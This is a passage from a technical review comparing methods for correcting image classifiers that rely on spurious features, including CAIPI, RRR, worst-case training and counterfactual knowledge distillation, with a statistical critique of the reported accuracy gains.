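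Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, tested CAIPI and RRR on photographs without an artificial patch. They selected 1,830 COCO photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, and flagged everything outside the person's outline. CAIPI's copies kept the person and distorted the background, for example by inverting its colours. A hybrid method added these copies to the training data and used the RRR loss.

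Each round of correction used five images. The researchers selected either images on which the network was uncertain or images it classified correctly with over 90% confidence. For RRR and the hybrid, they tried two explainers: Grad-CAM and bounded logit attention (BLA), a trainable module that selects which parts of the last convolutional layer the network uses.

To measure attention to the person, they calculated the Dice score,

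2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|),

where X is the set of pixels that the explanation marks and Y is the set of pixels inside the person's outline. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows five of the 23 results.

| Method | Images selected | Copies per image | Dice score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 0.316 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 0.343 | 75.4% |
| CAIPI | Confident | 5 | 0.502 | 66.1% |
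| RRR with BLA | Confident | – | 0.356 | 72.4% |
| Hybrid with BLA | Confident | 1 | 0.463 | 74.9% |

Satriani and colleagues present the 75.4% as a sign that CAIPI can even improve accuracy, but the test set is too small to support this. With 257 test images, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/257), or about 2.7 points at 74.6%. The 95% margin is more than five points either way, while the improvement is 0.8 points, or about two images. The 75.4% is also the best of 22 corrected settings, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true accuracy.

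The test set may have been even smaller. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712, which leaves out 118 of the 1,830 images. The accuracies of the baseline and all six CAIPI runs are exact multiples of 1/118, and none is a multiple of 1/257. The baseline would be 88 correct out of 118, and the best CAIPI run 89. If so, the improvement is a single photograph, and the standard error is four points. (The RRR and hybrid accuracies fit neither number.)

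The CAIPI run with the best Dice score was 8.5 points less accurate than the baseline. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors with 257 images and 1.4 with 118. Because both networks classified the same images, a paired comparison could be more precise, but it requires the number of images they classified differently.

The full set of results makes it more likely that correction reduces accuracy somewhat. Twenty of the 22 corrected settings were less accurate than the baseline, and CAIPI, RRR and the hybrid each averaged about 70%. However, the baseline was one of the two best of six networks, so its accuracy may have been partly luck. And if backgrounds are correlated with gender in the test photographs as they are in training, a network that ignores them loses accuracy even when the correction works as intended. A fair test would need photographs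 in which men and women appear equally often against each kind of background.

CAIPI's average Dice score was 0.44 when images were chosen for confident predictions and 0.32 when they were chosen for uncertain ones. This fits the earlier argument that a shortcut often produces confident, correct answers, which uncertainty-based selection misses. But choosing confident predictions lowered CAIPI's average accuracy by five points, while it raised the hybrid's by six. The results therefore support Satriani and colleagues' preference for confident predictions better for attention than for accuracy.

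They also report a fairer balance of errors. Men accounted for 46.2% of the baseline's errors and 48.0% of those made by the CAIPI run with the best Dice score. With about 65 errors, a share like this has a standard error of around six percentage points, so the 1.8-point change is not evidence of improved fairness.

### Averaged and worst-case changes

Heo and colleagues asked whether it is better to train on typical changes to the flagged feature or on the most damaging ones. Their averaged method adds random noise to the flagged pixels and trains the network to keep the right label. This resembles training on counterexamples and needs no gradients. Their worst-case methods minimise

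loss(x) + α · max loss(x + m·ε),

where m is the mask and the maximum covers every change ε of at most κ per pixel. One version searches for the worst change by following the loss gradient with respect to the flagged pixels for seven steps. The other calculates the range of values that each layer could produce and trains on the worst output within those bounds. It suits only small networks, and both versions require gradient access.

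All the correction methods did equally well on an earlier version of Decoy MNIST, so Heo and colleagues built a harder one. The decoy fills one half of each picture and the digit fills the other, with their sides chosen at random. At test time, the decoy indicates a wrong digit. The researchers also used the sugar beet leaves, with the background replaced by an average colour at test time, and skin images with coloured patches.

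| Method | Decoy, all digits | Decoy, worst digit | Leaves, worst class | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1% | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Averaged noise | 29.5% | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst case by search | 67.6% | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst case by bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and RRR | 96.9% | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
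| Bounds and RRR | 96.9% | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Averaged noise helped on the leaves but did far worse than the other methods on the large decoys. Heo and colleagues explain this with a linear model. Suppose D flagged features all equal the label, and one useful feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each flagged feature, their total weight is D/(D + K). With K = 10, that is 9% for one flagged pixel, 62% for sixteen and 98% for the 392 pixels in half an MNIST image. Averaging many pixels cancels out the noise, so the model can still predict the label from them.

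Some counterexamples avoid this weakness. If all the flagged pixels change by the same random amount, averaging them can't cancel the change, and their total weight in the same linear model is 1/(1 + K), or 9%, however many pixels are flagged. Replacing the whole region with one from a random training image also removes the original value instead of just blurring it. Heo and colleagues did not test such replacements, so their results for averaged noise probably understate what well-made counterexamples can do on large regions.

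Combining RRR with worst-case training improved accuracy on the decoys the most, from about 70% to 96.9%. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the network's gradients. RRR alone made the gradient in the decoy half tiny but also weakened it in the digit half. Worst-case training alone kept the digit half important but left some sensitivity to the decoy. The combination kept the digit half important without leaving that sensitivity.

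They also demonstrate the earlier problem with small derivatives on two-dimensional points with one flagged coordinate. After training with the RRR penalty, the decision boundary ran straight at every training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, while training with bounds produced a nearly straight boundary without weight decay.

On the skin images, RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining RRR with a search for the worst case gave 69.6% on the benign lesions without patches and 70.4% on the cancerous ones. These figures are averages of three runs, which sometimes differed by more than ten percentage points. Even so, a correction that makes the classifier miss more cancers could be worse in practice than the shortcut it removes.

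Heo and colleagues also tested reliance directly by painting over the patches on benign images. This lowered accuracy on these images from 99.0% to 62.2% for classifiers trained with the search method, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with bounds. The classifiers may therefore have differed in how much they still used the patch, but this did not show in worst-group accuracy, which was nearly the same for both methods. Results again varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 17 points after the patches were removed.

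The stronger methods take longer. On the skin images, RRR took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, the search 4.9 times and the bounds 2.2 times. Combined with RRR, the search took 7.0 times as long and the bounds 3.5 times. A user who can see only the model's predictions could imitate the search by making several random copies of each image and keeping the one that the model classifies worst. With ten candidates for each of 60,000 images, this takes 600,000 predictions per round. None of the four studies measured how well it works.

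### Conditions the tests leave out

The clearest successes come from small networks. Friedrich and colleagues' network for the decoy datasets had two convolutional layers, and Heo and colleagues' network had only a few fully connected layers. Corrections were least convincing for the larger networks, VGG16 on skin lesions and EfficientNet-B0 on photographs of people. Those datasets were also harder, so the studies can't separate the effect of network size from that of the data.

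In all these comparisons, the flags came from ready-made masks or a simulated user, never from people examining explanations. This probably matters most for counterexamples, because flags based on LIME can miss part of a patch, as the half masks did.

The decoy patches are also unusually easy to edit, because they sit in a corner and changing them leaves the digit or garment intact. Editing errors, which would harm counterexamples but not a gradient penalty, therefore have little effect on these results. Features such as hair length are harder to isolate, both for an edit and for a penalty's pixel mask.

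Every classifier in these comparisons was a neural network with usable gradients, because the gradient methods require them. The results therefore show what an owner gives up by choosing counterexamples when a gradient penalty is also available. They do not include accuracy figures for random forests or closed commercial models, for which there are fewer alternatives to counterexamples.

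## Image counterfactuals checked by a teacher

In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), an image editor changes a picture until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, then judges whether the picture's true class has changed too. This reverses the order used in the comparisons so far, where somebody marked the flagged feature before a program edited it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a 2025 paper from the same group, tested a later version on five datasets.

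### From a blond woman to a blond man

Suppose a classifier sorts the CelebA portraits into "blond" and "not blond". Its training set contains very few blond men, so it has learned to rely partly on sex. One round of CFKD then works as follows:

1. The editor takes a photograph of a blond woman and changes it until the classifier predicts "not blond".
2. The result shows a blond man. The face has changed, but the hair is as blond as before.
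3. The teacher compares the two pictures and judges that the person is still blond. The true class has not changed, so the teacher rejects the edit.
4. The program adds the picture of the blond man to the training set with the original label, "blond".
5. After repeating this for other photographs, the program retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

If the editor had darkened the woman's hair instead, both the true class and the prediction would have changed. The teacher would accept that edit because it suggests that the classifier uses hair colour. Later rounds repeat the procedure with the retrained classifier.

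A rejected counterfactual is therefore always a counterexample that the classifier currently gets wrong, whereas the classifier already gets some of CAIPI's copies right. Bender and colleagues continue each edit until the classifier gives the new class a probability of 80%, because training on images exactly on the decision boundary would barely change the classifier.

The teacher flags a feature after the image is edited, so nobody needs to know in advance that sex is a problem, or to outline it in the picture. This helps most with features that a mask can't isolate. The method grew out of work on a classifier for ovarian follicles in rats, which has to separate "primordial" from "growing" follicles by their layers of granulosa cells. Heatmaps showed that the model was not using these layers, but not what it was using instead. The edited images revealed that it was using size, because the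 editor turned one class into the other by changing the size of the follicle. In the 2025 version of this dataset, 776 of the 1,507 images show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so size alone classifies 82% of them correctly.

The teacher can only judge changes that the editor makes, and so cannot reject a feature that the editor never alters, even if the classifier relies on it. The teacher must also be able to recognise the true class in an artificial image, which for tissue samples requires a specialist.

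### Whether accepted edits join the training set

The 2025 paper describes this step inconsistently. According to its main text, every edit joins the training set, with the new label if the teacher accepts it and the original label if not. The paper's algorithm adds only the rejected edits, and its formal definition of one type of teacher also discards the accepted ones. The 2023 algorithm added both kinds, but the group's 2026 papers discard accepted edits, so the 2025 algorithm probably reflects current practice better than the main text does.

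In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) justify discarding accepted edits on the grounds that they usually belong to groups that are already common. Suppose the training set has 490 blond women, 490 dark-haired men, ten blond men and ten dark-haired women. A hair-color classifier that relies mainly on sex won't change its prediction when only the hair darkens. An edit that changes both the prediction and the true class has therefore probably turned a blond woman into a dark-haired man, and adding it to the training set would strengthen the correlation.

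An accepted edit that changed only the hair would show a dark-haired woman, a rare and potentially useful combination. But discarding it loses little, because the classifier already labels that picture correctly.

### Choosing a model by the acceptance rate

After several rounds, the user has to decide which version of the classifier to keep. Because validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation, CFKD judges each version by its *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts:

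feedback accuracy = accepted edits / all edits.

If the teacher accepts 40 of 200 edits before the correction and 150 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 20% to 75%. Bender and colleagues tested the measure on portraits in which a shift in brightness always accompanied the label. Feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on test images that lacked this correlation, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

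The measure needs no gradients and no test data free of the spurious feature, so it suits a user who can only query and refit the classifier. But it depends on the editor as well as the classifier. An editor that tends to change hair colour and leave faces unchanged would produce a high acceptance rate even for a classifier that still uses sex.

### Results with 1,000 images

In the 2025 paper's main experiment, each method received 1,000 images on every dataset except the follicles. In "Square", the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is spurious. "Smiling" uses portraits with a copyright tag whose opacity correlates with the label, and "Blond" is the task described above. In Camelyon17, the classifier has to tell whether microscope images of tissue show a tumour. The spurious feature is the hospital, which affects how the tissue is stained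 and scanned.

On these four datasets, the spurious feature had a correlation of 0.96 with the label. If both classes and both values of the feature are equally common, the feature and the label agree in 98% of images, or all but 20 in every 1,000.

The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and spurious feature. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would score 50%, because it would be right on two groups and wrong on the other two.

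| Dataset | No correction | Untargeted diffusion edits | GroupDRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

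GroupDRO trains the classifier to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst. DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. Each rare group has about ten images, so DFR can use only about 40 in total, which may explain why it barely helped on Square. CFKD can add as many images to a rare group as the editor can produce.

CFKD came first on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC, the penalty on a concept direction inside the network, scored 2.6 points higher. The paper describes CFKD's other leads as wide, but on Blond it beat DFR by only 1.6 points. The group's later papers follow the same protocol with 1,000 test images. If this paper also used 1,000, the standard error of a single accuracy near 79% is about 1.3 points, so the lead on Blond could be chance. The leads on Square and Smiling are much too large to be explained by chance.

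CFKD also worked on Square and Smiling when the spurious feature agreed with the label in every training image. DFR and RR-ClArC can't be used in that case because some of the groups they need are empty. The gains were smaller for a linear classifier on top of UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images. CFKD raised that classifier's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR raised it to 73.6%.

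### What the teacher knew

Most of these results use an *oracle teacher*, a second classifier trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. The oracle accepts an edit only if its own prediction matches the corrected model's new one.

The 2025 paper compares the oracle with three other teachers on Square, with the correlation lowered to 0.6:

- A *human teacher* judged the edits in the side-by-side interface described earlier.
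- A *mask teacher* used a map M with +1 at the relevant pixels and −1 elsewhere. It added up the absolute change at each pixel multiplied by M and used the sign of the total. If an edit changed the square by 30 units and the background by 50, the total was −20, so the change was mostly in the wrong place.
- A *random teacher* decided by chance.

The oracle gave the best result after one round, and the human and mask teachers also improved the classifier. With the random teacher, the classifier fell to chance level. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. The random teacher is a harsh control because it gives many edited images the wrong label. The untargeted diffusion edits in the table are a fairer control, and they had no effect on three of the five datasets. The mask teacher needs the pixel-by-pixel marking that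 CFKD is supposed to avoid.

The 2025 paper argues that its main comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because the rival methods received perfect group labels, which mark whether each training image contains the spurious feature. CFKD received no group labels, but its oracle was trained on additional data without the correlation and could label any new image the editor produced. Such an oracle may be more useful than group labels for 1,000 images, only about 20 of which are exceptions to the correlation.

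Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that an oracle is unsuitable for real use. Its training data would not be available, and if they were, the user should train the classifier on them directly. CFKD still improved the classifier when the artificial correlation was zero, which suggests that the oracle's extra data mattered. This improvement did not come from removing the shortcut under test, and the 2025 paper attributes it to knowledge about other, unknown spurious features.

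A fairer comparison would give a person a fixed amount of time, either to judge edits for CFKD or to label groups for the other methods. The human results are encouraging but limited. In one of the 2023 experiments on portraits, a person's judgements worked about as well as the oracle's. For the follicles, which had no oracle, the edits began to change the granulosa cells instead of the size after a person had judged three rounds of 100 edits. Bender and colleagues reported no accuracy for that test. The oracle experiments on portraits used 500 edits per round for up to twelve rounds, and making up to 6,000 judgements would be a lot of work for an expert.

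### Repeat tests by the same group

Delzer and Bender reimplemented CFKD and four of its rivals and compared them in settings where data was scarce and correlations were strong. They ran the rivals once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters a model's heatmaps to find images that the model classifies in similar ways. They report that CFKD was the most consistently effective method, and that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups. They also found that validation sets contained too few exceptions to the correlations for tuning the methods reliably.

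With SpRAy, the competing methods no longer get perfect labels, which makes their side of the comparison more realistic. But Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent replication. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) applied the same loop to datasets in which one class is much rarer than the other, again with oracle teachers.

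### Gradients for making the edits

CFKD's correction step needs only new training images and a way to retrain the classifier. The step before it, finding an image edit that changes the prediction, is more demanding. The 2023 version followed the classifier's gradient through a generative model, which kept the edited images realistic. Without the generative model, the same search tends to produce changes too faint to see.

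The editors in the 2025 paper all use diffusion models and gradients. ACE, DiME and FastDiME differentiate the classifier itself. SCE, the editor used for the main results, first trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients and differentiates the copy instead. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), which introduced SCE, found that SCE changed the prediction only about 2% of the time without the smoothing.

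| Dataset | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

Whether CFKD worked depended on the editor. Only SCE helped on all three datasets, and DiME and FastDiME made the classifier worse on Camelyon17.

SCE takes gradients from a copy of the classifier, so a user with query-and-refit access could in principle train that copy on the classifier's predictions. The copy might rely on different features from the original, as with the student models described earlier, so the user would have to submit each edited image to the original classifier and keep only those that change its prediction. The group's experiments don't test this approach on a closed model.

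### Editors that need only predictions

Some image editors don't need the classifier's gradients. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) search the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder for a direction that changes the classifier's decision across a whole dataset. The search requires only a single image and access to the classifier's inputs and outputs. Another black-box editor, TIME, uses a text-to-image model.

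The same group's DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders) is a gradient-free editor that researchers have tested inside the CFKD loop. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* describes an early version, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended one.

DiDAE uses a pretrained network to turn an image into a list of numbers, z. A dictionary supplies directions v, each meant to represent one property, such as hair colour. To edit the image, the program adds δ·v to z, and a diffusion model draws the result. A linear model, w·z + b, fitted to the classifier's outputs, shows which way to move. Its score changes by δ(w·v), so it reaches the decision boundary at

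δ = −(w·z + b) / (w·v).

For example, if the score is 2 and w·v = 0.5, δ would have to be −4. The program moves past this point to the most extreme value found in real images on that side, then checks whether the actual classifier has changed its prediction.

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with the gradient-based editors and with DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder that stands in for methods such as TIME and Global Counterfactual Directions. The table shows how much of the gap each editor closed between the uncorrected classifier's average group accuracy and 100%. Camelyon17 was harder than in the 2025 paper because the hospital an image came from now predicted its label perfectly in the training data.

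| Editor | Uses gradients | Square | Blond | Camelyon17 | Edits per second on Blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Yes | 69.1% | 16.0% | −3.9% | 0.02 |
| ACE | Yes | 38.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | Yes | 66.3% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.5 |
| SCE | Yes | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% | 0.02 |
| DAE | No | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.6 |
| DiDAE | No | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 14.3 |

DiDAE beat SCE on two of the three datasets. It was also hundreds of times faster on Blond, where editing 1,000 portraits would take SCE about 14 hours and DiDAE just over a minute. A correction loop can therefore work well without the classifier's gradients.

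The comparison with SCE is less clear than the table suggests. On Blond, the researchers fitted DiDAE's dictionary to CelebA's attribute labels, which gave it information SCE did not have. On Square, they trained DiDAE's image encoder on the properties that generate the pictures. On Camelyon17, the dictionary used no such labels, but DiDAE's result had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs, and they ran SCE only once.

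Results for the weaker editors also vary between the group's papers. With FastDiME on Square, CFKD closed 76% of the gap in the 2025 paper, 9% in the January 2026 version of DiDAE and 66% in the later version. With DiME, it closed 0%, 0% and 69%. Small differences between editors are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

DiDAE can also reduce the teacher's work. Every edit along one direction should change the same property, so the teacher can look at a set of examples and judge the direction once. For ten directions, three classifiers and 100 edits each, this takes ten decisions instead of 3,000. When these judgements replaced the oracle in single runs, the share of the gap closed hardly changed on Square but fell from 32.7% to 20.9% on Blond. The directions were less clean on Blond, and one decision accepts or discards all the edits along a direction.

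In a test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the first author acted as the teacher for a classifier of freight and passenger cars. DiDAE's edits suggested that the classifier used a view along railway tracks as a sign of a freight car. After the correction, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The uncorrected classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars photographed with tracks. Classifying that one freight car correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the 0.8-point improvement. The classifier may have relied on the tracks, but there are too few of these photographs to show that the correction removed that reliance.
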